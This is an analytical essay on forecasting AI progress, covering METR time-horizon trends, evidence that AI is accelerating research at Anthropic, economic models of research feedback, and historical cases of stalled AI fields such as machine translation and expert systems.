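In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from the index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would mean a delay of only a year and a half, the time five doublings take at the current pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and forecasts that extend METR's trend will be further off each year. Four months is a short period, though, and his comparison uses extrapolated time horizons where METR had no reliable measurements.

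### The jump to Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a jump, but the size of the jump depends heavily on the measure. On Anthropic's version of the index (AECI), the company made about six months of progress in three, which is a three-month jump by AI Impacts' definition. METR's estimates, if taken literally, show no jump. They rose from 12 hours to 16 in two months, slightly less than the trend of one doubling every four months would predict, but the intervals are so wide that the true gain could have been several times larger.

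*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolates from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours to estimate 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It cites as evidence that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are far too few to determine a time horizon, and an estimate of around 40 hours, like the AECI estimate described earlier, fits the results just as well.

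The jump was also mostly specific to Anthropic. On Epoch AI's index, the company's best public model went from 155.0 in February 2026 to 162.5 in June, with Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that gain would have taken more than six months, but it took four. OpenAI had already reached 158.6 in March and 161.7 in April, so part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. Between early March and early June, the best score from *any* company rose by 3.9 points, compared with the 3.7 expected from the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that sceptics make a similar argument about hacking, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. A milestone arrives when the leading company reaches it, so forecasters should shorten their timelines less for Mythos Preview than Anthropic's own trend would suggest.

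The usual explanation for the jump is still the model's size. Wiblin saw progress return to its old pace by July 2026, which was mild evidence for a level jump rather than an early arrival of later progress.

By November the July reading looked incomplete, because Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Drawing one line through a jump and the faster growth after it would exaggerate the pace, so dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a separate slope afterwards. The new pace was 1.63 times the earlier one, and a jump alone didn't fit. The figure is rough because Anthropic had kept METR from publishing most of the data, but a jump combined with a change of pace now seems more likely than either by itself.

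### How soon a change of pace would show

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also used simulations to estimate how quickly a sudden acceleration in AI progress could be detected. The researchers generated benchmark scores for invented histories in which AI suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, then fitted a line with one bend to the results. They counted a speed-up as detected when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

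With a moderate amount of noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did, and the size of the speed-up had little effect.

The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulated histories with no change of pace, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if it catches every real doubling, an alarm is only 2.6 times as likely when the pace has doubled as when it hasn't, so a forecaster who gave a doubling a 10% chance should raise that to 23%. A one-time jump like Mythos Preview might also set off the alarm, but none of the simulated histories contained one.

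Measurement error makes a change in pace hard to detect. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the best model would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, but the 90% interval for a single model such as Claude Fable 5 extends about three points in each direction. Several models in a row would have to score above the old trend before anyone could be confident. Epoch AI changed its fitting method in November 2026 partly for this reason, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

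On the real data up to late 2025, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast as before. The researchers had set the threshold for flagging an acceleration at 2, so the largest known change of pace in the series would have fallen just short of it.

### A curve that levels off

The same time horizons can support a forecast in which progress soon stops. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth was already slowing.

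They also proposed an explanation. In their model, a time horizon is the product of a base model's ability and a boost from reasoning:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big).$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are S-shaped functions of the release date $d$, the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their scale, and $r$ is zero for models without reasoning. Base models improved quickly and then levelled off, but the addition of reasoning kept the total growing. In the fit, base models improve fastest in November 2024 and reasoning improves fastest in June 2026. After that, growth ends without another breakthrough of similar size.

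Ge and colleagues prove that a product of many staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off once the last curve has passed its midpoint. In the simplified version they use for the proof, the percentage growth rate can only fall over time, so it couldn't have produced the 2024 speed-up. The version they fitted to the data can produce that speed-up because reasoning starts contributing partway through.

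The single S-curve fitted past data well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, while METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which counts a doubling from 2 seconds as much as a doubling from 2 hours. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on data outside its fit. METR objects to such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

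Later results have not matched either fit. An S-curve levels off at twice the height of its steepest point. METR's estimates for models from around June 2025 were between one and a half and two hours, so if the curve was steepest then, its ceiling would be roughly three and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which it later corrected to about 12 hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is more than twice the ceiling.

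The two-part model did better but still predicted too little progress. It stays close to METR's old seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then flattens. That trend would have reached six or seven hours by July, but Mythos Preview had passed that level in the spring, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is about six times as long. Ge and colleagues had also attributed the levelling-off of base models to the prohibitive cost of making them larger, but if Mythos Preview's gains did come mainly from size, at least one company was willing to pay that cost.

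They presented their curves as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, and the conditional part of their argument, which resembles Branwen's point about stacked S-curves, still holds. But a forecaster can't tell from a curve fitted to past results how many sources of improvement remain, and so needs other evidence about when each one will run out.

*METR Time Horizons* makes a more specific forecast of this kind, that growth in time horizons should fall back to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace, about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024, to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low level. A company's total computing power soon limits such increases. There was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. If the slowdown comes in 2027 and returns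 time horizons to their seven-month doubling, they will grow a little more than threefold a year.

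## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, each gain can make the next one come sooner. In the example of an index that gains 10 units a year, a one-time jump of 10 units saves one year, whether the milestone is 60 or 120 units away. Suppose instead that every 10 units gained help researchers enough that the next 10 take a fifth less time. Then 60 units take 3.7 years instead of six, and 120 units take 4.7 years instead of twelve.

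### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

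The main measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only errors in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. A milestone five years away at the old pace would be about 4.5 years away at 1.1 times that pace, and about 1.7 years away at 2.9 times.

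The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier figures are too low, 1.9 probably exaggerates the speed-up. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the growth since then look more impressive.

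Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, because they continue along the steeper line. From the public models alone, one could still argue for a single step. But two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, the graph contains less independent evidence than its number of points suggests.

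METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same factor that the AI Futures Project inferred. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it is much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from everything else. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about this, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

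The timing also counts against AI as the only explanation. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and their improvements only show up once the next model has finished training. Mythos Preview therefore came too late to cause an acceleration that began in October 2025. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role at first. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast. If so, a straight line through the whole year would underestimate the current pace.

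### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the published AECI scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check how METR arrived at 80% or verify its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026) considers that finding significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

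Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous about the main conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data. It justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. This commercial reason is plausible, since a method that doubled the pace of progress would be very valuable to a competitor.

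Outsiders have to treat METR's conclusion partly as testimony. One reason to give it weight is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence had to change their minds. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Readers of Anthropic's publications should have been less surprised, because six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

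Public information can also be out of date. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecaster who took "not yet" to mean that a factor of 2 was still far off would have been misled.

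### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

She starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of training compute, $g_c$, and algorithmic efficiency, $g_a$. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve $m$ times as fast to double the total:

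$$m\,g_a+g_c=2(g_a+g_c),\qquad m=2+\frac{g_c}{g_a}.$$

So $m$ is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ matter equally, so that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{LE}$ (a Cobb-Douglas function). If AI adds only labour, it has to multiply labour by $m^2$ to make algorithms improve $m$ times as fast. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

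This is enough to double the pace only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thinks that, after several months of this, AI may now be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company's staff and experimental compute each triple every year, which is just enough to keep algorithms improving steadily. AI then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which takes four times as much labour. After six months, algorithms are as good as the company had expected them to be after a year, and the remaining ideas are as hard to find. Without AI, the company would have had six more months to reach this point, and its staff and compute would each have grown by another factor of 1.7. If labour alone has to make up for that missing growth, it must triple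 again to keep the doubled pace, reaching 12 times what it would be without AI.

If the pace of algorithmic progress had tripled instead, the factor would go from 9 to 81 in the same six months. It's hard to believe that AI has made anyone's research 81 times as fast. Either the pace has less than tripled, AI's contribution is quite recent, or some of the assumptions are wrong.

The equal weights for labour and compute are a convenient guess, and the answer depends heavily on them. If labour has weight $w$ instead of one half, the required factor at the start is $m^{1/w}$:

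| Weight on labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

A tenfold speed-up here is equivalent to every researcher doing everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. A team of ten would get less done, because its members have to coordinate and they duplicate each other's work. In Redwood Research's essay on Mythos, Greenblatt doubted even a fourfold speed-up. If Cotra's calculation is right, either Greenblatt was wrong or AI has become much more useful since then.

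### Polls and lines of code

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the average from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The agreement means little, because slightly different weights would have given her 4 or 20. The staff figure also comes from informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

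Such answers are likely to be too high. A participant in *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, cited a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their own work. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers.

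Counting code avoids the problem of self-report. Anthropic's staff each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. But Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

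Coding is only part of research, so the productivity gain from more code depends on how large a part it is. Suppose output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else, and only the amount of code changes. Eight times the code then makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive if coding has a weight of one half, but only 1.7 times if it has a weight of one quarter. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs than people did, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write. Both figures are below Cotra's 4 to 9, but AI also helps with other parts of research, which a count of code doesn't measure.

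### When experiments have to wait

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try far more ideas. This gain may not continue at the same rate, because once an experiment takes only an hour to set up, the researcher mostly waits for a free chip.

A Cobb-Douglas function leaves out this limit. It implies that a company could make up for any shortage of compute with enough labour, though at a steep price. Suppose instead that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

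$$\frac{2}{1/L+1/E},$$

with both inputs starting at 1. Ten times the labour then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.8, and unlimited labour by a factor of 2. Under Cotra's assumption, ten times the labour would have given 3.2.

If this second formula were right, AI labour could not have doubled overall progress at Anthropic, because that would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. So anyone who believes METR's estimates of the pace and AI's share of it should also believe that compute for experiments has not been such a tight limit so far. Direct estimates don't settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites work by Whitfill and Wu whose estimates range from no substitution between research labour and compute to easy substitution.

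AI could also get more out of the same chips. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If AI could speed up the company's real experiments this much, researchers could run many more of them. But engineers have probably already optimised the code that uses the most compute, so the gains there should be far smaller.

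AI workers need compute too. At OpenAI, spending on AI per researcher roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, by dprkay's reading of the company's graph. Spending for a researcher at the 90th percentile reached $7,500 a day. If that figure reflects customer prices and the real cost is a tenth as much, four more doublings would raise the cost to $12,000 a day, or about $3 million per researcher in a working year. At the same pace, this would take less than five months. Companies can find cheaper ways to run their models, but dprkay thinks this might delay the increase by only a few months.

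### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, asks whether better AI alone could keep making research faster at a company with a fixed number of chips and a fixed staff. In his model, AI improves research by becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability, and by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency.

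AI's capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, or progress slows down. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but everyone still waits for the people who do the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as returns to research, which must both be above 1:

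$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R},\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}.$$

Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year in his baseline (the rate $g_\nu$), and research staff grows about 2.4-fold a year (the rate $g_R$). Dividing the first rate by the second gives $r_E=1.07$, so doubling all the research ever done would slightly more than double efficiency, which is just enough to produce the next doubling.

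He measures capability by METR's time horizons, which grow at the rate $g_h$, and counts only the share $s$ of that growth, 46%, that comes from better software. The parameter $k$ measures how quickly research tasks become rarer as they get longer. With his value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The last parameter, $\sigma$, measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Together, these values give $r_C=3.45$, well above 1.

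All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He says that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are too noisy and come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

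The largest source of uncertainty about the outcome is how fast efficiency grows. Learning that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic redacted details of algorithmic progress, among other things, from METR's assessment, so the company may already have much better data on it than anyone outside.

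The model is probably too optimistic in some respects. It assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, although models still do badly at work that depends on judgment. In the baseline, capability has enough slack to absorb a fairly large error of this kind. More seriously, the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If either kind of compute is a tight limit, acceleration could fade even when both returns are above 1.

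Two forecasters could give almost the same date for a milestone three years away even if one thinks the lower of the two returns is just above 1 and the other thinks it is just below. In the long run of the model, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{r-1}$, where $r$ is the lower return. The pace rises by 7% per doubling if $r=1.1$ and falls by 7% if $r=0.9$. With $r=2$, it would double each time.

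Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Tadepalli's central estimates don't support compounding that fast in the long run, but his long-run formula applies only after AI has taken over most of the research. Until then, progress can speed up a lot even if $r$ is below 1, because companies are adding AI labour to human labour. Compute and staff are also still growing, which his calculation deliberately ignores.

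## Cases of stalled progress and of obstacles that gave way

Even a strong feedback loop in AI research could stall at an ability that more labour and better software don't bring any closer. AI has stalled at obstacles like that a few times before. We can compare those cases with the earlier model with two hypotheses, in which a missing breakthrough had a 4% chance of arriving each year.

### Machine translation

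In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating 49 selected Russian sentences into English, with a vocabulary of 250 words. It produced clear sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." Newspapers wrote about a bilingual machine, and researchers predicted more breakthroughs soon. The US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over roughly a decade.

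The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed the results for the government, concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human help, and that nobody would in the near future. ALPAC (1966) printed passages from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology, and pointed out that the samples from 1954 were more readable. The US Air Force's system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. Another system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". A third often printed several possible meanings and left the choice to the reader.

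In one study, people read Russian documents in machine translation, with and without corrections by a human editor. The table compares them with people who read human translations.

| | Physics, uncorrected | Physics, corrected | Earth sciences, uncorrected | Earth sciences, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of accuracy | 10% | 3% | 16% | 5% |
| Loss of speed | 21% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
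| Loss of comprehension | 29% | 13% | 25% | 23% |

Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, thought machine translation had hit a "semantic barrier", because a machine could not translate adequately until it understood the text. He was sure that automatic translation would come eventually, but said nobody knew how soon.

The committee also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per thousand English words, while the Air Force's machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words after correction, so the prices are only roughly comparable. Funding might therefore have been cut even if the machines had been somewhat better.

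US funding for machine translation largely ended after the report, although the committee had wanted the research to continue for its scientific value. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that a few US projects remained, including those at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Machine translation became widely useful about forty years later, with services such as Google Translate. These services learned from large collections of human-translated text, first with statistical methods and later with neural networks. The statistical systems had little understanding in Yngve's sense, but millions of people found them good enough to use.

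### Combinatorial explosion

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation within "much less than 25 years". In 1972 the main British funder of university science asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill (1973) found that most researchers were disappointed, and he gave one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows very rapidly as problems get larger.

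Many programs of the time solved problems by searching through possible sequences of actions. With $b$ options at each step, there are $b^n$ sequences of $n$ steps. If $b$ is 10, a computer that can check ten billion sequences can look 10 steps ahead, and one a thousand times as fast can look only 13 steps ahead. A rule of thumb that safely discards seven of every ten options helps much more, because it lets the slower computer look about 21 steps ahead.

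In 1973, the rules that researchers call heuristics had to come from people. Lighthill observed that programs succeeded only when programmers had put in a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, and the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs.

John McCarthy, another founder of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He thought the harder problem was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. But he too called the field only moderately successful so far.

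Lighthill's review contributed to large cuts in British AI research, but the historian Thomas Haigh doubts that it had much effect elsewhere. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), he writes that the funder had commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from a laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress had barred the military's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without a direct military purpose. The ban arose from concerns about military influence on universities and was unrelated to progress in AI.

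Meanwhile, membership of the main American computing society's AI group grew about 23% a year, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Haigh suggests that the cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. A forecaster who took the cuts to mean that AI research was ending would have been wrong, but membership measures interest in AI, not whether researchers were getting closer to solving the technical problems.

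Some technical problems were solved in unexpected ways. McCarthy thought that master-level chess would require programs to recognise the patterns that human players call chess ideas. He lost a £250 bet on computer chess that came due in 1978. Programs did reach master level in the 1980s and beat the world champion in 1997, but mainly through faster computers and better search. In Go, which has many more options per move, search stagnated until neural networks learned to recognise promising positions. Pattern recognition was therefore unnecessary for chess but important for Go, which would have been hard to know in 1973.

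Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that human-scale general intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and machines smarter than people by 2000. He reported an opposing view, common among people who had studied the programs, that general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. The pessimists were right about that, but their argument would have been little help in predicting when after 2000 such systems would arrive.

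### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Disappointed by general reasoning methods, many researchers tried to put specialists' knowledge into programs. These programs, called expert systems, applied rules that engineers collected by interviewing experts. Edward Feigenbaum, their best-known advocate, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

The most famous expert system, XCON, worked out which parts the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for each customer's computer, and started with 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though in other accounts that was the total over six years. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars on AI.

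At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years, in which self-driving vehicles failed, start-ups collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to get money. Much of this had happened by the end of the decade, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

Expert systems couldn't learn, so people had to write and update every rule, and a case that the rules didn't cover could produce an absurd answer. Large systems were also hard to keep consistent. If any two rules can conflict, 480 rules have about 115,000 pairs to check, and ten times as many rules have about a hundred times as many pairs. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Most companies couldn't afford that, and some had to hire new experts even though the software was meant to replace experts.

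To overcome this brittleness, Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out in 1983 to write down everyday knowledge as rules. He expected this to take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program was supposed to learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules but never reached the stage of learning by reading, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. The project stalled despite having hundreds of millions of dollars.

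The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987 for a different reason. Lisp was the main programming language of AI, and several companies sold expensive computers designed to run it. Ordinary workstations then became fast enough to run the same programs for less, and an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. This would have happened even if expert systems had been a lasting success.

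DARPA also cut its spending on AI, and Haigh dates the resulting AI winter to the two decades after the late 1980s. But research on neural networks, which a leading AI textbook had dismissed in two sentences in 1983, continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. From about 2012, neural networks overcame many of the problems that had defeated expert systems, because they can learn from examples what no engineer has written down as rules.

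If we count from the ALPAC report, the Lighthill report and the collapse of the late 1980s, the three stalls lasted roughly 40, 40 and 25 years. Three solutions in about 105 years of stalls is 3% a year, close to the 4% in the model. This rate is probably too low for an obstacle that AI faces today, because people remember these stalls for their length, and far more researchers with far more computing power are now looking for solutions. The three solutions also weren't independent, since all of them relied on learning from large amounts of data, and one advance might likewise solve several obstacles that look unrelated today.

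### Self-driving cars

DARPA gave up on a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987, but some of the researchers it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University kept working. In 1995 their minivan steered itself for nearly all of a trip across the United States, while people operated the pedals. It took another 25 years before Waymo, a sister company of Google, let the public in Phoenix order rides in cars with nobody at the wheel.

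Such rides are now common in some cities. As of September, 14 cities had the service (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

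Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even 20,000 would be only about one in 14,000 vehicles in the United States.

An invented example shows why the gap between demonstration and use can be so long. Suppose a car needs human help once every 50 miles, and is safe enough to sell once it needs help only every 500,000 miles. If the rate of failures halves every year, this takes thirteen years. But even the first version completes a ten-mile demonstration without help 82% of the time, so it is hard to tell the first version from the last by watching one such trip.

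A similar problem affected the 1954 translations, which used selected sentences, and SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s that discussed a table of toy blocks in fluent English. Lighthill reported that SHRDLU had revived many researchers' optimism. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later admitted that he had carefully scripted its famous conversation and that the program never worked reliably, even when limited to toy blocks.

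Self-driving cars are a poor guide to how long coding agents take to become useful, because a programmer can discard a failed attempt and try again. They are a better guide to work in which one mistake can kill someone or lose a lot of money. The Automated Coder milestone probably depends mostly on work that can be retried, while wide economic use of AI requires a good deal of work in which mistakes are that serious.

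### Abilities that may still be missing

Dwarkesh Patel's main candidate for today's obstacle is the lack of continual learning. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast. In an essay for the podcast, he rated models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and learning what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his preferences during a session, but lost them when it ended.

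He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. He thought that if AI progress had stopped at that point, AI would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment, even with more data on each job.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that AI learning differed from human learning only in degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. Current models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed many more examples, but both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought that ordinary extra training would probably make models better at the podcast tasks, and that companies simply hadn't made this training easy to do.

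Greenblatt added that models in mid-2025 failed at three-hour programming tasks for other reasons, mainly because they got confused or handled long tasks badly. Later results support him. Software time horizons have since risen to about a working week, and coding agents became useful in late 2025, without a known solution to continual learning. The Automated Coder might therefore not need it, even if Patel is right about a video editor's job.

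Learning from few examples is a closely related difficulty. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and that companies would soon use $10^{27}$ in a single training run, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as much as a person does from the same computation, existing hardware would be enough to train systems far beyond human ability. But a method that learns from fewer examples might need much more computation for each one, which would make the gain slower.

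Patel also expects a very large jump in the value of AI when someone solves continual learning, because copies of one model could work in many different jobs and combine what they learned. But he expects to see the jump coming, since companies have a reason to release a crude version early. In reply, one of the people behind *AI 2027* described a possible crude version, in which the developer retrains a model every week, and later every day, on its recent work. Continual learning could therefore explain both a long stall and a sudden leap after it.

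Patel was also doubtful about computer use, meaning work on ordinary software through the screen. An AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and developers have few recordings of people doing such work. His view fits METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Closing that gap would take five to seven doublings, or 19 to 24 months at the current pace for software tasks. Computer use would then reach a time horizon of one working week during 2028, the year by which Patel gave AI an even chance of doing a small business's taxes. This estimate assumes that computer use improves as fast as software has, and it is based on a 50% success rate, which is much too low for a tax return.

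Messy, long-running work remains difficult for the best models. METR's and Epoch AI's trials are fairly strong evidence that AI can't yet design useful evaluations or do Epoch AI's work to its standard. They are weaker evidence about how far AI is from doing so, because the number of models that pass could stay at zero for several years while models improve, as an exact-match score can.

### From contest mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis

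Mathematics is the clearest case of AI quickly solving problems that had seemed far beyond it. In July 2024 the best AI score on a mock American school competition was 10%. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known research problem.

That September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The solution ran to 166 pages, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. He also notes that the solution built on two human mathematicians' approach, and that OpenAI and a rival team disagreed about who deserved the credit. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

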